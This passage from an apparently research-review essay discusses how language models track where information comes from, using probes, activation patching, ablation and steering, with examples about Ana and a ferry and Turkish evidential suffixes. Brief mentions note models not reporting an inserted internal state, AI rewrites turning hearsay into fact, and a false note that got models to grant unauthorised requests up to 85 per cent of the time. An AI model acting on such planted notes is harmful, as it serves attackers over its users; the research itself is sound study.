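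The denials show that a model's failure to report information is weak evidence that it lacks the information. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a "pain" state was inserted into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, a probe could detect it where the answer formed, and the model could learn to name it without error. Yet however the model was asked, it did not report the state clearly more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

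None of these experiments asks a model whether an ordinary answer came from the passage or from its weights and then checks the reply against the source the model used. Replacing King Henry III's name in the passage, as suggested for the AttriWiki probe, could provide this check. Suppose the answer changes in 70 of 100 cases. Always guessing "from the passage" would be right 70 times, and another model that reads the transcripts might be right 75 times. If the model's own reports were right 90 times, they would contain information about the source that the transcripts don't supply.

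## Changing activations to test whether source information is used

Models' reports about their sources are hard to check, partly because the researcher usually doesn't control the internal state the report should describe. Interventions give the researcher that control.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Two sentences that differ only in Ana's evidence are enough to show how the main methods work:

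- "The ferry left at noon, as Ana herself saw."
- "The ferry left at noon, as Ana was told."

The ferry left at noon in both sentences. A model that understands them should answer "yes" to "Did Ana see it leave?" after the first and "no" after the second.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on the "told" sentence and saves the activations at one layer and token, then runs it on the "saw" sentence, overwrites the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and asks the question. If the answer changes to "no", the copied activations carried information that affects it. Replacing the activations for "herself saw" with those for "was told" before the first layer amounts to editing the sentence, so a changed answer would be expected. A change after patching only the final full stop would be more informative, because the full stop starts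 out the same in both runs.

Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. Suppose "told" sentences lie further than "saw" sentences along the unit vector *u* = (0.8, 0.6). For the activations (3, 1), the component along *u* is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3*u* leaves (0.6, −0.8), whose component along *u* is zero. If the model used this direction to tell the sentences apart, it should now do worse on "Did Ana see it leave?" but no worse on questions about the departure time. Zero isn't always neutral, though. If the component averages 3 for "saw" sentences and 5 for "told" sentences, setting it to 4 for every sentence would disturb the model less than setting it to zero, which lies outside both groups.

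Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations, as Lindsey did to insert concepts such as "bread". In this example, adding 2*u* to (3, 1) gives (4.6, 2.2), whose component along *u* is 5, the average for "told" sentences. Researchers often compute the direction from the average activations of two groups, as Hong and colleagues did. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) calls this method "difference in means" steering.

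The point in the text where the averages are taken affects what the direction does. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the activations used to build the direction, in three models and four families of tasks. The strongest directions came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour had already appeared in the text. A "told" direction collected just before the model answers "Did Ana see it leave?" might therefore encode only the coming "no". Collecting it from the sentences alone, before any question, reduces this risk.

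### Which answers should change

If an intervention changes only the source of the claim, shifting the sentence's activations from "saw" to "told" should change the answer to "Did Ana see it leave?" but not the answer to "What happened?". Checking the second answer is equally important, because a large enough shift in almost any direction will change some answers.

Even both halves together leave room for a simpler explanation, since the intervention might just make the model say "no" more often. A question that should change from "no" to "yes" can rule this out:

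| What the intervention really does | "Did Ana see it leave?" | "Is Ana relying on someone's word?" | "When did the ferry leave?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the source | Yes → no | No → yes | Stays at noon |
| Makes "no" more likely | Yes → no | Stays at no | Stays at noon |
| Makes the model doubt the claim | May become no | Unclear | Moves away from noon |

Asking when the ferry left is a better test than asking what happened, because a model could reasonably answer "what happened?" with "Ana saw the ferry leave", which mentions the source. The researcher should also try adding a random direction of the same size. If that changes the first answer as often as adding the "told" direction does, the "told" direction has no special role.

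Adding a second person to the prompt makes the test harder to pass. If Ana saw the ferry leave and Bo saw the café close, an intervention at the tokens about Ana should leave the answer about Bo unchanged. If that answer changes, the direction may represent hearsay in general rather than whose evidence is hearsay.

### Features behind a probe and features behind an answer

A direction that a probe finds may fail this test even if the probe is accurate. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined four probes (for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They replaced part of each layer's computation with an approximation built from many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, for example, responds mainly to the names of cities and countries.

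For each prompt, the researchers traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which contributed to the model's most probable next token. Some features contributed to both. They then ablated the features in each group and recorded the probe's score and how often the next token changed. These are the results for Gemma:

| Probe | Score before | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed, without probe-only features | Next token changed, without output-only features | Next token changed, without shared features |
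|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

Removing the probe-only features reduced the toxicity score by more than half and never changed the next token. Removing the output-only features nearly always changed the next token but moved the probe's score by less than one point. In Llama, removing the probe-only features never changed the next token for any of the four probes, but the truthfulness result means little because that probe was only 55 per cent accurate and had about 11 features to remove.

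The contrast partly reflects how the researchers formed the groups. The probe-only group leaves out every feature that the tracing had linked to the next token, so removing it should have little effect on that token. Removing the shared features is a better test of whether the probe's information reaches the output, and it changed both the score and a sizeable share of next tokens. Palit and colleagues also used only 50 prompts per concept. Rates such as 25 per cent can't come from exactly 50 prompts, so the true number behind some of the figures is unclear.

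Testing only the next token may also miss information that the model uses to answer questions. After a harassment report that quotes an insult, a model can predict "removed" without much information about how toxic the insult was, but it would need that information to answer "Is the quoted remark toxic?". Similarly, removing the features behind a source probe might not change how the model continues a story about a ferry, but could still make its answer to "Did Ana see it leave?" wrong. Palit and colleagues show that a high probe score can depend largely on features with no effect on the next word, which is a good reason to test the probe's direction on questions that need the information.

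### Switching between the passage and the weights

Interventions have been more successful at controlling whether a model answers from its context or its weights. The strongest evidence comes from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024), which begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction. For example, in both prompts the context is that the capital of France is London, and the question is what the capital of France is. The correct answer is "Paris" if the instruction is to ignore the context and "London" if the instruction is to listen only to the context.

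They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow these instructions, then patched activations between the two prompts at the last token. Copying the outputs of the attention components in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When they switched it towards the context, the word "London" didn't become probable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the choice between the sources, and later layers retrieve the chosen answer.

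The researchers then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that carries this choice. They trained it for its effect: exchanging the components along it between the two prompts had to exchange the answers. To use it, they removed the original component and put in a fixed value *c*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* + *cu*,

with *c* = 6 for the context and *c* = −6 for the weights. For the activations (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the ferry example, setting the component to −6 gives (−4.2, −4.4).

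The researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and counted a case as correct only if the model answered "London" at 6 and "Paris" at −6. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent when it had the written instructions. The same direction worked in 73 per cent of cases on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not been trained on the task. It also worked on other sets of questions, and the researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

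Because the training optimized for any direction that changes the answer, it could have found one that the model doesn't normally use. This is less likely given that versions of the model that followed the written instructions better also placed the two kinds of prompt further apart along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908. The direction was less effective when the context gave only part of the answer. A model can copy the answer from "(5+1)/2 = 7", but given "5+1 = 8" it still has to divide by two. The direction may therefore partly control copying.

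Other studies support parts of this picture and complicate others:

- *REAL* (2025) ranked the layers of Llama 3 8B by how well a classifier trained on each one performed on questions with conflicting sources. Interventions at the best layers, which were 5, 11, 12 and 13 to 16, substantially improved the model's accuracy on two datasets. Here, good decoding was a useful guide to where an intervention would work.
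- *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that copying from the context is easier to induce than recall. This is plausible, since an answer in the prompt is always available to copy, while recall works only if the model has stored one.
- *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads that favoured the context switched to favouring memory when the conflict changed slightly, and the effects of several interventions did not simply add up.
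- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found a direction that moves a 14-billion-parameter model both towards and away from the notes an agent has stored. Any fact in the prompt might use the same direction, so the study also compares these notes with the same facts presented plainly.

The scoring also matters, because a model that stops answering "London" may not have switched to "Paris". *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) steers at one layer and the final token, then searches the first 256 tokens of the reply for both answers. It separately counts replies that contain only the stored answer, only the context's answer, both, or neither. An intervention that merely damages the model would increase the number of replies with neither answer.

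Minder and colleagues' result is good evidence that models have a simple internal control over which source they use, but weaker evidence that they keep a record of the source afterwards. Changing such a record should change the reply to "Did you read that in the passage?" without changing the answer itself, but setting this direction changes the answer from "Paris" to "London". A cleaner test would use a passage that correctly gives Paris as the capital. Both settings should then produce "Paris", and the researcher could check whether the model's account of where it got the answer changes with the setting.

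### The same prediction with different evidence behind it

All these experiments measure an intervention's effect by the answer the model gives. Yet two people can give the same answer and respond differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both expect heads half the time, but one more head should change the first person's estimate much more.

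For an observer who starts with no preference about the coin, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* tosses is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Both people start at 0.5. After another head, the first moves to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second to 22/43, or about 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and call the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured both in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, using six ways of giving a model the same prediction:

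| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every toss in order | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
| Told rate | A source's estimate, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | An order to assume a certain probability | Unlimited |
| Steering | A record, plus a direction added to its activations | The same as the record |
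| Transplant | A short record, with activations copied from the end of a record of 64 | 64 |

They used the two activation routes only in smaller sets of models where they could change activations and measure the effect. After each route, the models received the same new tosses, usually sixteen, with either 25 or 75 per cent heads. The researchers then fitted the equation

*p*<sub>after</sub> = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ,

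where π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new. The slope *a* is the influence that the old evidence still has, and *S* is the influence of the new. With *m* new tosses, the weight is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

If *a* = 0.64, *S* = 0.32 and *m* = 16, raising the old proportion from 25 to 75 per cent raises the prediction by 0.32, and the same change in the new tosses raises it by 0.16. The old evidence has twice the influence of the 16 new tosses, so *w* = 16 × 0.64 / 0.32 = 32 observations. An ideal observer who had seen 32 tosses would have these slopes, because the formula for the probability gives *a* = 32/(32 + 16 + 2) and *S* = 16/(32 + 16 + 2). If a model keeps all its answers too close to 50 per cent, the weight stays the same because both slopes shrink by the same factor.

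### What 64 observations were worth

An ideal observer would give 64 tosses a weight of 64 whether they came as a record or a summary, and however the researcher asked about them. The models did neither. Li and colleagues asked one question about the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and another about the probability of heads on the next toss, which should give the same figure. These are the weights for five of the nine models:

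| Model | Record, hundred tosses | Summary, hundred tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 observations counted as 20 to 53 when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct comparison, the researchers paired records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate for the next toss, then added the same sixteen tosses to each. The two estimates moved by different amounts in five of the six models they ran on their own machines.

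The told rate is the route closest to reported evidence, and its weight depended heavily on the question. Qwen3 8B gave it the weight of 288 observations when asked about a hundred tosses, but only 10 when asked about the next toss. Llama 3.1 8B didn't revise a told rate at all with the hundred-toss question, but gave it a weight of 54 with the next-toss question. The prompt also gave the source's past accuracy as either 95 or 55 per cent. A sensible listener would rely less on the less accurate source from the start and abandon that source's estimate sooner when the tosses contradicted it. Of the six locally run models, only Qwen3 32B did both with the hundred-toss question.

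Writing out the counts largely removed these differences. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. The same 64 observations were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. The models followed their written counts even when the counts were wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount would change the answer, Qwen3.8 27B gave the answer that matched its own count.

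Commercial models were closer to the ideal. Gemini 4 Argon gave both records and summaries a weight of 58 to 64 with its reasoning switched off, although it still reasoned on 5 per cent of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave records 67 to 72 and summaries 39 to 49. The evidence for irregular weights is therefore stronger for open models that answer directly than for language models in general.

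### Beliefs written into the activations

Li and colleagues steered the models by taking the average difference in activations between records with 75 and 25 per cent heads and adding it once, at the last 4 or 16 positions of a record of sixteen tosses. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the change remained in Llama and at most 24 per cent in Qwen, whereas over 40 per cent of the difference between real records remained in both models.

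The new evidence, not just the extra text, removed the steered prediction. The prediction remained when an equally long description of a town library replaced the new tosses.

In the two 8B models, steering changed the probability of heads as the next item in the sequence but hardly changed the number the models gave when asked about the next hundred tosses. Similarly, in the ferry example, steering with a "told" direction might make a model continue a Turkish sentence with -mIş but still answer "yes" to "Did Ana see it leave?" A researcher who measured only the suffix would then overestimate what had changed.

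Qwen3.8 27B behaved differently from the other two models. It kept 34 to 61 per cent of the steered change after sixteen tosses, compared with 29 per cent for real records, and its stated estimates also moved. Three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward from token to token, whereas ordinary layers draw directly on each earlier token. That might explain the difference, but the model is also larger and newer than the other two, and it was the only model with this design in which the researchers could test steering.

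Li and colleagues also tried to change the weight without changing the prediction. They added the average difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses to a short record, and separately copied activations from the end of a long record into a short one. Neither method worked. In Qwen3.8 27B, a record of 64 tosses had a weight of about 21 observations, measured on the next item in the sequence. A short record with copied activations had a weight of about 2, the same as in a control condition.

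### Re-reading the evidence or storing a label

Li and colleagues propose that the models do not store how much evidence supports a belief. A model recalculates this from the evidence in its input each time it answers. On this account, new tosses easily remove the prediction that steering produces in the 8B models because the text contains no tosses to support it, and written counts help because they put a total in the input that the model can use.

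The most direct support comes from an experiment that hid part of a record from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers blocked everything after a record of 64 tosses from drawing on the first 48. The model had already processed the last 16 with the first 48 visible, so it could have carried a running total forward in them. The weight nevertheless fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, which is somewhat below the 6.6 for an ordinary record of 16. The record's influence on the current prediction fell by a similar proportion, to about a third of its original level.

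This is fairly strong evidence that Llama needs access to the earlier tosses. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a separate store of weight, because hiding the tosses reduced both the prediction's content and its weight. The failed transplants covered at most four positions in the middle layers, so they could have missed a count spread over the rest of the record. Re-reading also can't fully explain the results for summaries, because the models often failed to use the total even when it was stated in plain numbers. The proposal fits the two 8B models best. Before running the larger models, the researchers predicted that new evidence would erase steered beliefs there too, but this prediction failed in Qwen3.8 27B, the only larger model in which it could be tested.

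If models look up the source of a claim only when a question requires it, the activations at the end of "The ferry left at noon, as Ana was told." may contain no label that later answers rely on. When asked whether Ana saw the ferry leave, the model would attend to "was told". A probe at the full stop could still detect a copy of those words, but changing the activations there would not affect the answer. A failed intervention at that token would be poor evidence that the model lacks source information, since the relevant activations might be at the earlier words.

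The comparison with coins has limits, because a source with three possible types should be much easier to carry forward than a count of 64, and a model might store one but not the other. Researchers could test this with the hidden-record method. They would let the model process the whole sentence, then block the question and answer from drawing on "as Ana was told" while leaving the full stop visible. If the model could still answer correctly how Ana knew, across many sentences with different markers and situations, some later token must carry the information. Patching that token from a "saw" sentence should then reverse the answer about Ana without changing the answer that the ferry leaves at noon. If the model could no longer answer correctly, it was probably relying on the words themselves.

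## What tests from linguistics cannot show about neural networks

Balanced sentences and careful interventions can rule out many explanations for a probe's score. Researchers who use them still assume that categories developed for human speakers suit a neural network, and that a probe's success or failure shows whether the network has those categories.

### Witnesses in the text

The speaker of "I saw the ferry leave" has direct evidence that it left. A model trained only on text has no such evidence, so a probe for "direct" can at most detect a fact about a person in the text. One might conclude that the model can't represent direct evidence because it has none of its own.

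A historian who wasn't at a battle can still keep track of who saw it and who only heard about it. Models seem to keep track of something similar. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. If he can't observe them, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

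The researchers then copied activations from stories in which the character could observe the other into stories in which he couldn't. Copying the activations of the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between these ranges, copying either set alone failed, but copying both together worked. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves information from the sentence about visibility when it processes the question.

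The stories stated who could observe whom, and the question was what Bob believed, not how he knew. If Carla told Bob about the coffee, he would have the same belief based on different evidence. As in the test with Ana and the ferry, patching activations between "Bob watched Carla fill the cup" and "Carla told Bob what was in the cup" could show whether the model represents what type of evidence another person has.

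Keeping track of Bob's evidence is different from marking one's own. *The subjective heart of evidentiality* argues that an evidential expresses a state of the speaker's own mind. In one example, a teammate in an escape-room game tells Alexis that the clue is in the left corner. A German speaker can use the hearsay verb *sollen* to report what Alexis thinks. The sentence no longer works if Alexis watches a silent video of the game and concludes that someone told one of the players about the clue, but doesn't realise that she is that player. By analogy, a model could represent the evidence of everyone in a story and still have no evidence of its own to express when it writes *koşmuş* in an answer. It might use the suffix only because a person would have used it there.

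A model's input is the closest thing it has to its own evidence. Li and colleagues tested models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and found that a record of coin tosses changed how the models continued the sequence but hardly changed their stated estimate. A rate stated in the prompt did change the estimate. These models therefore responded differently to data and to a claim about the data. Part of the difference may come from the format, because a list of tosses prompts a model to continue it.

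Images and tool results come closer to perception. Unlike a message from the harbour master, a harbour camera's picture of the departing ferry involves no testimony. A probe that separates the two may be detecting only the difference between image and text. To rule this out, a researcher could add a photograph of a handwritten note that reads "The ferry has left", which is an image containing testimony, and an automatic log of the ferry's position, which is text but not testimony. Linguists define direct evidence by a speaker's senses, so their definitions don't settle whether the log counts as direct.

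### Judgments without speakers

Linguists test evidentials by asking native speakers which sentences are acceptable in which situations. In one of Korotkova's examples, two hikers find fresh tracks, and only one of them, Kit, can read tracks. The other hiker can use an evidential form in Bulgarian to ask Kit "Did a bear pass here?", because the question is about what Kit infers. If only the person asking can read tracks, the same form is unacceptable. Korotkova reports the same pattern in German, Japanese and Turkish.

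The closest a model comes to a speaker's judgment of a sentence is the probability it assigns to that sentence, which also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. A researcher can ask the model for a judgment instead, but the answer may depend on how the request is worded, as it did when Karakaş and Şimşek tested models on Turkish suffixes.

People are also less consistent than textbook examples suggest. Linguists disagree about what -DI means, and the Turkish speakers in the same study were divided between the two suffixes even when the source was trusted. Unstable answers are therefore a reason to use many prompts and measure the variation, as in any experiment with people. Probes avoid part of the problem, because a researcher can read the model's activations on a sentence without asking it a question.

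Linguists also assume that speakers of a language largely share a grammar, which lets them generalise from a few people. But models that give similar answers may compute them differently. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. At their final layers, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M gave people's completions probabilities that had a correlation of 0.92. Yet the predictions read from each layer developed gradually in Pythia and changed sharply at the very end in GPT-2.

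Most activation studies use open models of moderate size, often around 8 billion parameters, because anyone can download their weights. Whether or not researchers found a representation of evidence type in Llama 3.1 8B, the result might not hold for a much larger commercial model. Prakash and colleagues examined models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which is a better basis for a general claim.

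Tokenisation causes another problem that linguists don't have with speakers. A tokeniser may split one Turkish verb before the suffix -mIş but keep another whole. At the verb's last token, a probe would then read activations that started from a bare suffix in one case and from a whole verb in the other. Researchers can limit the comparison to verbs that split the same way, or read the activations at the full stop.

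### Transfer between languages

A model trained on Turkish has to predict -DI or -mIş at many past-tense verbs, so information about the speaker's evidence is often useful. In English, the same information helps predict the occasional "reportedly" and a few other phrases. Turkish text may therefore teach a model to track evidence more thoroughly than English text does.

A probe trained on Turkish sentences with the suffixes -DI and -mIş might also separate English eyewitness accounts from secondhand reports that contain no marker. If so, it couldn't be relying on the suffixes alone. It might still be detecting certainty, so the English test would also need confident secondhand reports and hesitant eyewitness accounts.

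This transfer couldn't support a three-way division, because the Turkish suffix -mIş covers both report and inference. To test that division, the researcher would have to train the probe on English situations of all three types and test it on Turkish sentences whose context shows which of the two -mIş means. Success would show that the distinction between report and inference doesn't depend on English words or on the suffix.

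Neither result would show that Turkish grammar taught the model the distinction, since the model was trained on both languages. Comparing a model trained only on Turkish with one trained only on English wouldn't settle this either, because their training texts would differ in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would train two small models on the same Turkish text, with every evidential -mIş replaced by -DI in one copy. A probe could then test whether each model distinguishes the lunch on the pier from the harbour master's phone call when the verb is the same. If only the model trained on the original text did, it would have needed the suffix to learn the distinction. If both did, context alone would be enough, which would make it more likely that English text is enough too.

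If the Turkish probe fails to transfer, the model may encode the same distinction along different directions in the two languages, or the probe may have learned only to tell two suffixes apart. The researcher could test whether probes for certainty and tense transfer between the same sentences. If they do but the probe for evidence type doesn't, a general mismatch between the languages is less likely to explain the failure.

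### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can also fail within one language, even when the model performs the task perfectly. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, trained three small transformers, networks of the same general type as language models, on an arithmetic problem. The input is four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* between 0 and 15. The answer *y* comes from two intermediate values, where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16:

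*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16,

*z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16,

*y* = *z*₃ mod 8.

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), *z*₂ is 4, *z*₃ is the remainder of 21, which is 5, and the answer is 5.

Belay trained these networks only on the final answers, and all three reached 100 per cent accuracy. He then looked for *z*₂ in one of them with linear probes at 20 combinations of layer and token. None met the criteria he had set in advance. The best probe identified *z*₂ in 23.8 per cent of cases, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing among 16 equally common values. For the remainder of *z*₂ after division by 8, the best probe was right in 45.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The probes therefore found part of the information, and Belay suggests that the rest may be spread out, non-linear or organised in some other way.

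The network may also never have computed the value that Belay was looking for. The answer depends only on the remainder of *z*₂ after division by 8. If *z*₂ were 12 instead of 4 in the example, *z*₃ would be 13 and the answer would still be 5, so training only on answers doesn't require the network to distinguish 4 from 12. A probe that found this remainder 45.5 per cent of the time and guessed between the two possible values of *z*₂ would be right about 23 per cent of the time, close to the best result. The network could also skip the sum *a* + *b* + *c* by multiplying each number by five before adding.

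A model can answer "Did Ana see it leave?" by distinguishing seeing from all other sources of knowledge. It doesn't need to distinguish reports from inferences, so a probe for all three types of evidence could fail even if the model always answers correctly. Researchers should choose questions that require the distinction they are testing.

More flexible probes can sometimes find what linear ones miss. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But flexible probes are also better at memorising labels, as Hewitt and Liang's control task showed. Using one after a linear probe fails may therefore replace a false negative with a false positive.

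A failed attempt at steering is open to a similar objection. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares two ways of reading the right word from a layer. The first applies the model's own output step directly to the activations, and the second corrects the activations with a small neural network before applying that step. When the second does much better, such as finding the word in 90 per cent of cases rather than 40, this suggests that the information is there in a non-linear form and that steering is unlikely to work.

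However, researchers should not assume non-linear encoding whenever a probe fails. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a variable that affects its behaviour. It mentions such representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, and disputed evidence for one in a model trained on the board game Othello. A null result is more informative if the same method, with the same number of sentences, succeeds on a comparable property. If linear probes detected certainty in the ferry sentences with 95 per cent accuracy but remained at chance on evidence type at every layer and token, a linear representation of evidence type would be unlikely.

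### Criteria for a representation

A successful probe raises the question of when a pattern in the activations represents evidence type. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts criteria from philosophical work by Harding. By these criteria, an internal state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

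In the paper's example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. A state in the child's mind might represent that the faces have the same expression. The state would carry information about the faces, and the child would need it to answer. If it represented the expressions as different when both faces were smiling, it would be wrong, and so would the child's answer.

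**Information** is the easiest criterion to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it as mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If half the ferry sentences are direct and half are reported, the uncertainty about the evidence type is 1 bit. If a probe identifies each type correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain once its output is known, so the output carries about 0.53 bits of information about the evidence type.

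Carrying information is a weak requirement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without needing a cognitive system. Even a network that has learned nothing can carry information in a form that a linear probe reads easily. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this by transforming two numbers in a fixed, random way and passing the result through a network. With about 100 or more hidden units, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly even when the network's weights were random.

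Kutluozen and colleagues found a difference between the trained and untrained networks when they reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two numbers explained. The numbers explained 99 per cent in one version of the trained network with 1,024 units, compared with about 20 per cent in the untrained network. A low figure for the ferry sentences would be hard to interpret, because topic and wording probably account for most of the variation even in a model that represents evidence type. Running the same sentences through a copy of the model with random weights would be a more useful check. If the probe did equally well on that copy, its score wouldn't show that training had taught the model anything about evidence. Kutluozen and colleagues tested vision models, so it is uncertain how often this problem affects language models.

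Showing **use** requires an intervention that changes the answers that should depend on what an internal state represents. Yetman compares an internal state to a map of Toronto, which someone can use to find a street or to soak up spilled milk. Only finding the street depends on what the map shows. Similarly, if an intervention changes the answer about Ana because it damages the activations, the change doesn't show that the model uses what the state represents.

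Yetman also requires that the state support robust behaviour, which small changes in the surrounding conditions don't disrupt. A direction that affects "Did Ana see it leave?" but not "Was Ana there when it left?" would do poorly on this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as requirements for a belief-like representation, and treat each as a matter of degree. Representing evidence type also seems to be a matter of degree, since a model might use a direction when it answers questions about Ana but not when it chooses a Turkish suffix.

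The possibility of error is the least tested criterion. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state carries the information that the ferry left only if the ferry did leave. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, if a state represented only the information it carried in this sense, it could never misrepresent anything. Yetman's four conditions, which he considers jointly sufficient, don't include the possibility of error.

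When a probe mislabels the type of evidence a speaker had, it can be hard to tell whether the error is the model's or the probe's. Suppose a probe labels 50 eyewitness sentences "reported". If the model says that the speaker relied on someone else's word in 45 of them, it has probably misrepresented the speaker's evidence. If it correctly says that the speaker saw the event in 45 of them, the probe has probably misread the activations. In the first case, moving the activations to the probe's "direct" side should also correct the model's answers.

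An intervention can succeed too easily if the researcher may choose any mapping between the activations and the categories. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that, with unrestricted mappings, almost any sufficiently large network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it. Researchers could then seem to find the category of evidence type in a model that doesn't have it in any useful sense.

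The paper responds by asking whether a proposed representation helps to predict what the system does with new inputs. If the child represents sameness, she should also manage the task with arrows instead of faces. A representation of evidence type should likewise extend to kinds of evidence that the researcher didn't use to find it, such as feeling the quay shudder as the ferry left or finding a note about the departure under the door.

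### Rival categories

A model might organise the same sentences by other categories than direct, reported and inferred. It might track whether the event was in the speaker's view, whether the speaker is certain, or whether the text attributes the claim to someone else. These often coincide, but a researcher can write sentences that separate them:

| Sentence | Evidence type | In view | Certain | Attributed |
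|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure the ferry left, because I watched it go." | Direct | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I think it was the ferry that I saw leaving." | Direct | Yes | No | No |
| "My eyes were shut, but I definitely heard the ferry leave." | Direct | No | Yes | No |
| "The captain says the ferry left, and I certainly saw it go." | Direct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The harbour master told me the ferry had left, and I'm sure she's right." | Reported | No | Yes | Yes |
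| "The berth was empty, so the ferry had certainly left." | Inferred | No | Yes | No |

To compare the categories, the researcher could write many versions of each sentence, average the activations for each kind of sentence and measure the distances between the averages. If the model mainly tracks evidence type, the average for hearing the ferry with closed eyes should be closer to the average for watching it than to the average for finding the empty berth. If the model mainly tracks what was in view, it should be closer to the average for finding the empty berth. The researcher can then test the category that fits best by intervening on the activations. For example, making a claim "attributed" should change the model's answers about who made it, but not its answers about whether the speaker saw the ferry.

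Some of these rivals are also categories in human languages. Matthewson describes a word in St'át'imcets for events that the speaker sensed but didn't see. Karakaş and Şimşek mention a framework that separates the source of information, the speaker's commitment to the claim, and the structure of the speaker's information state. The labels for rival categories need to be separate too. *FACTWASH* (2026), which concerns AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, has one label for whether a sentence is "hedged" and another for whether it is "attributed". Its definition of "hedged" includes second-hand claims, so a confident report would count as hedged. A probe trained on those labels couldn't show whether the model treats hearsay and uncertainty as the same thing.

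Studies of model outputs suggest that neither attribution nor evidence type fully explains how models respond. The contrast Kwon found between "reportedly" and "rumor has it" also appears with other hearsay phrases. In another test with the false note about Alice, unauthorised requests succeeded 85 per cent of the time after "sources say" but 35 to 45 per cent of the time after "someone said".

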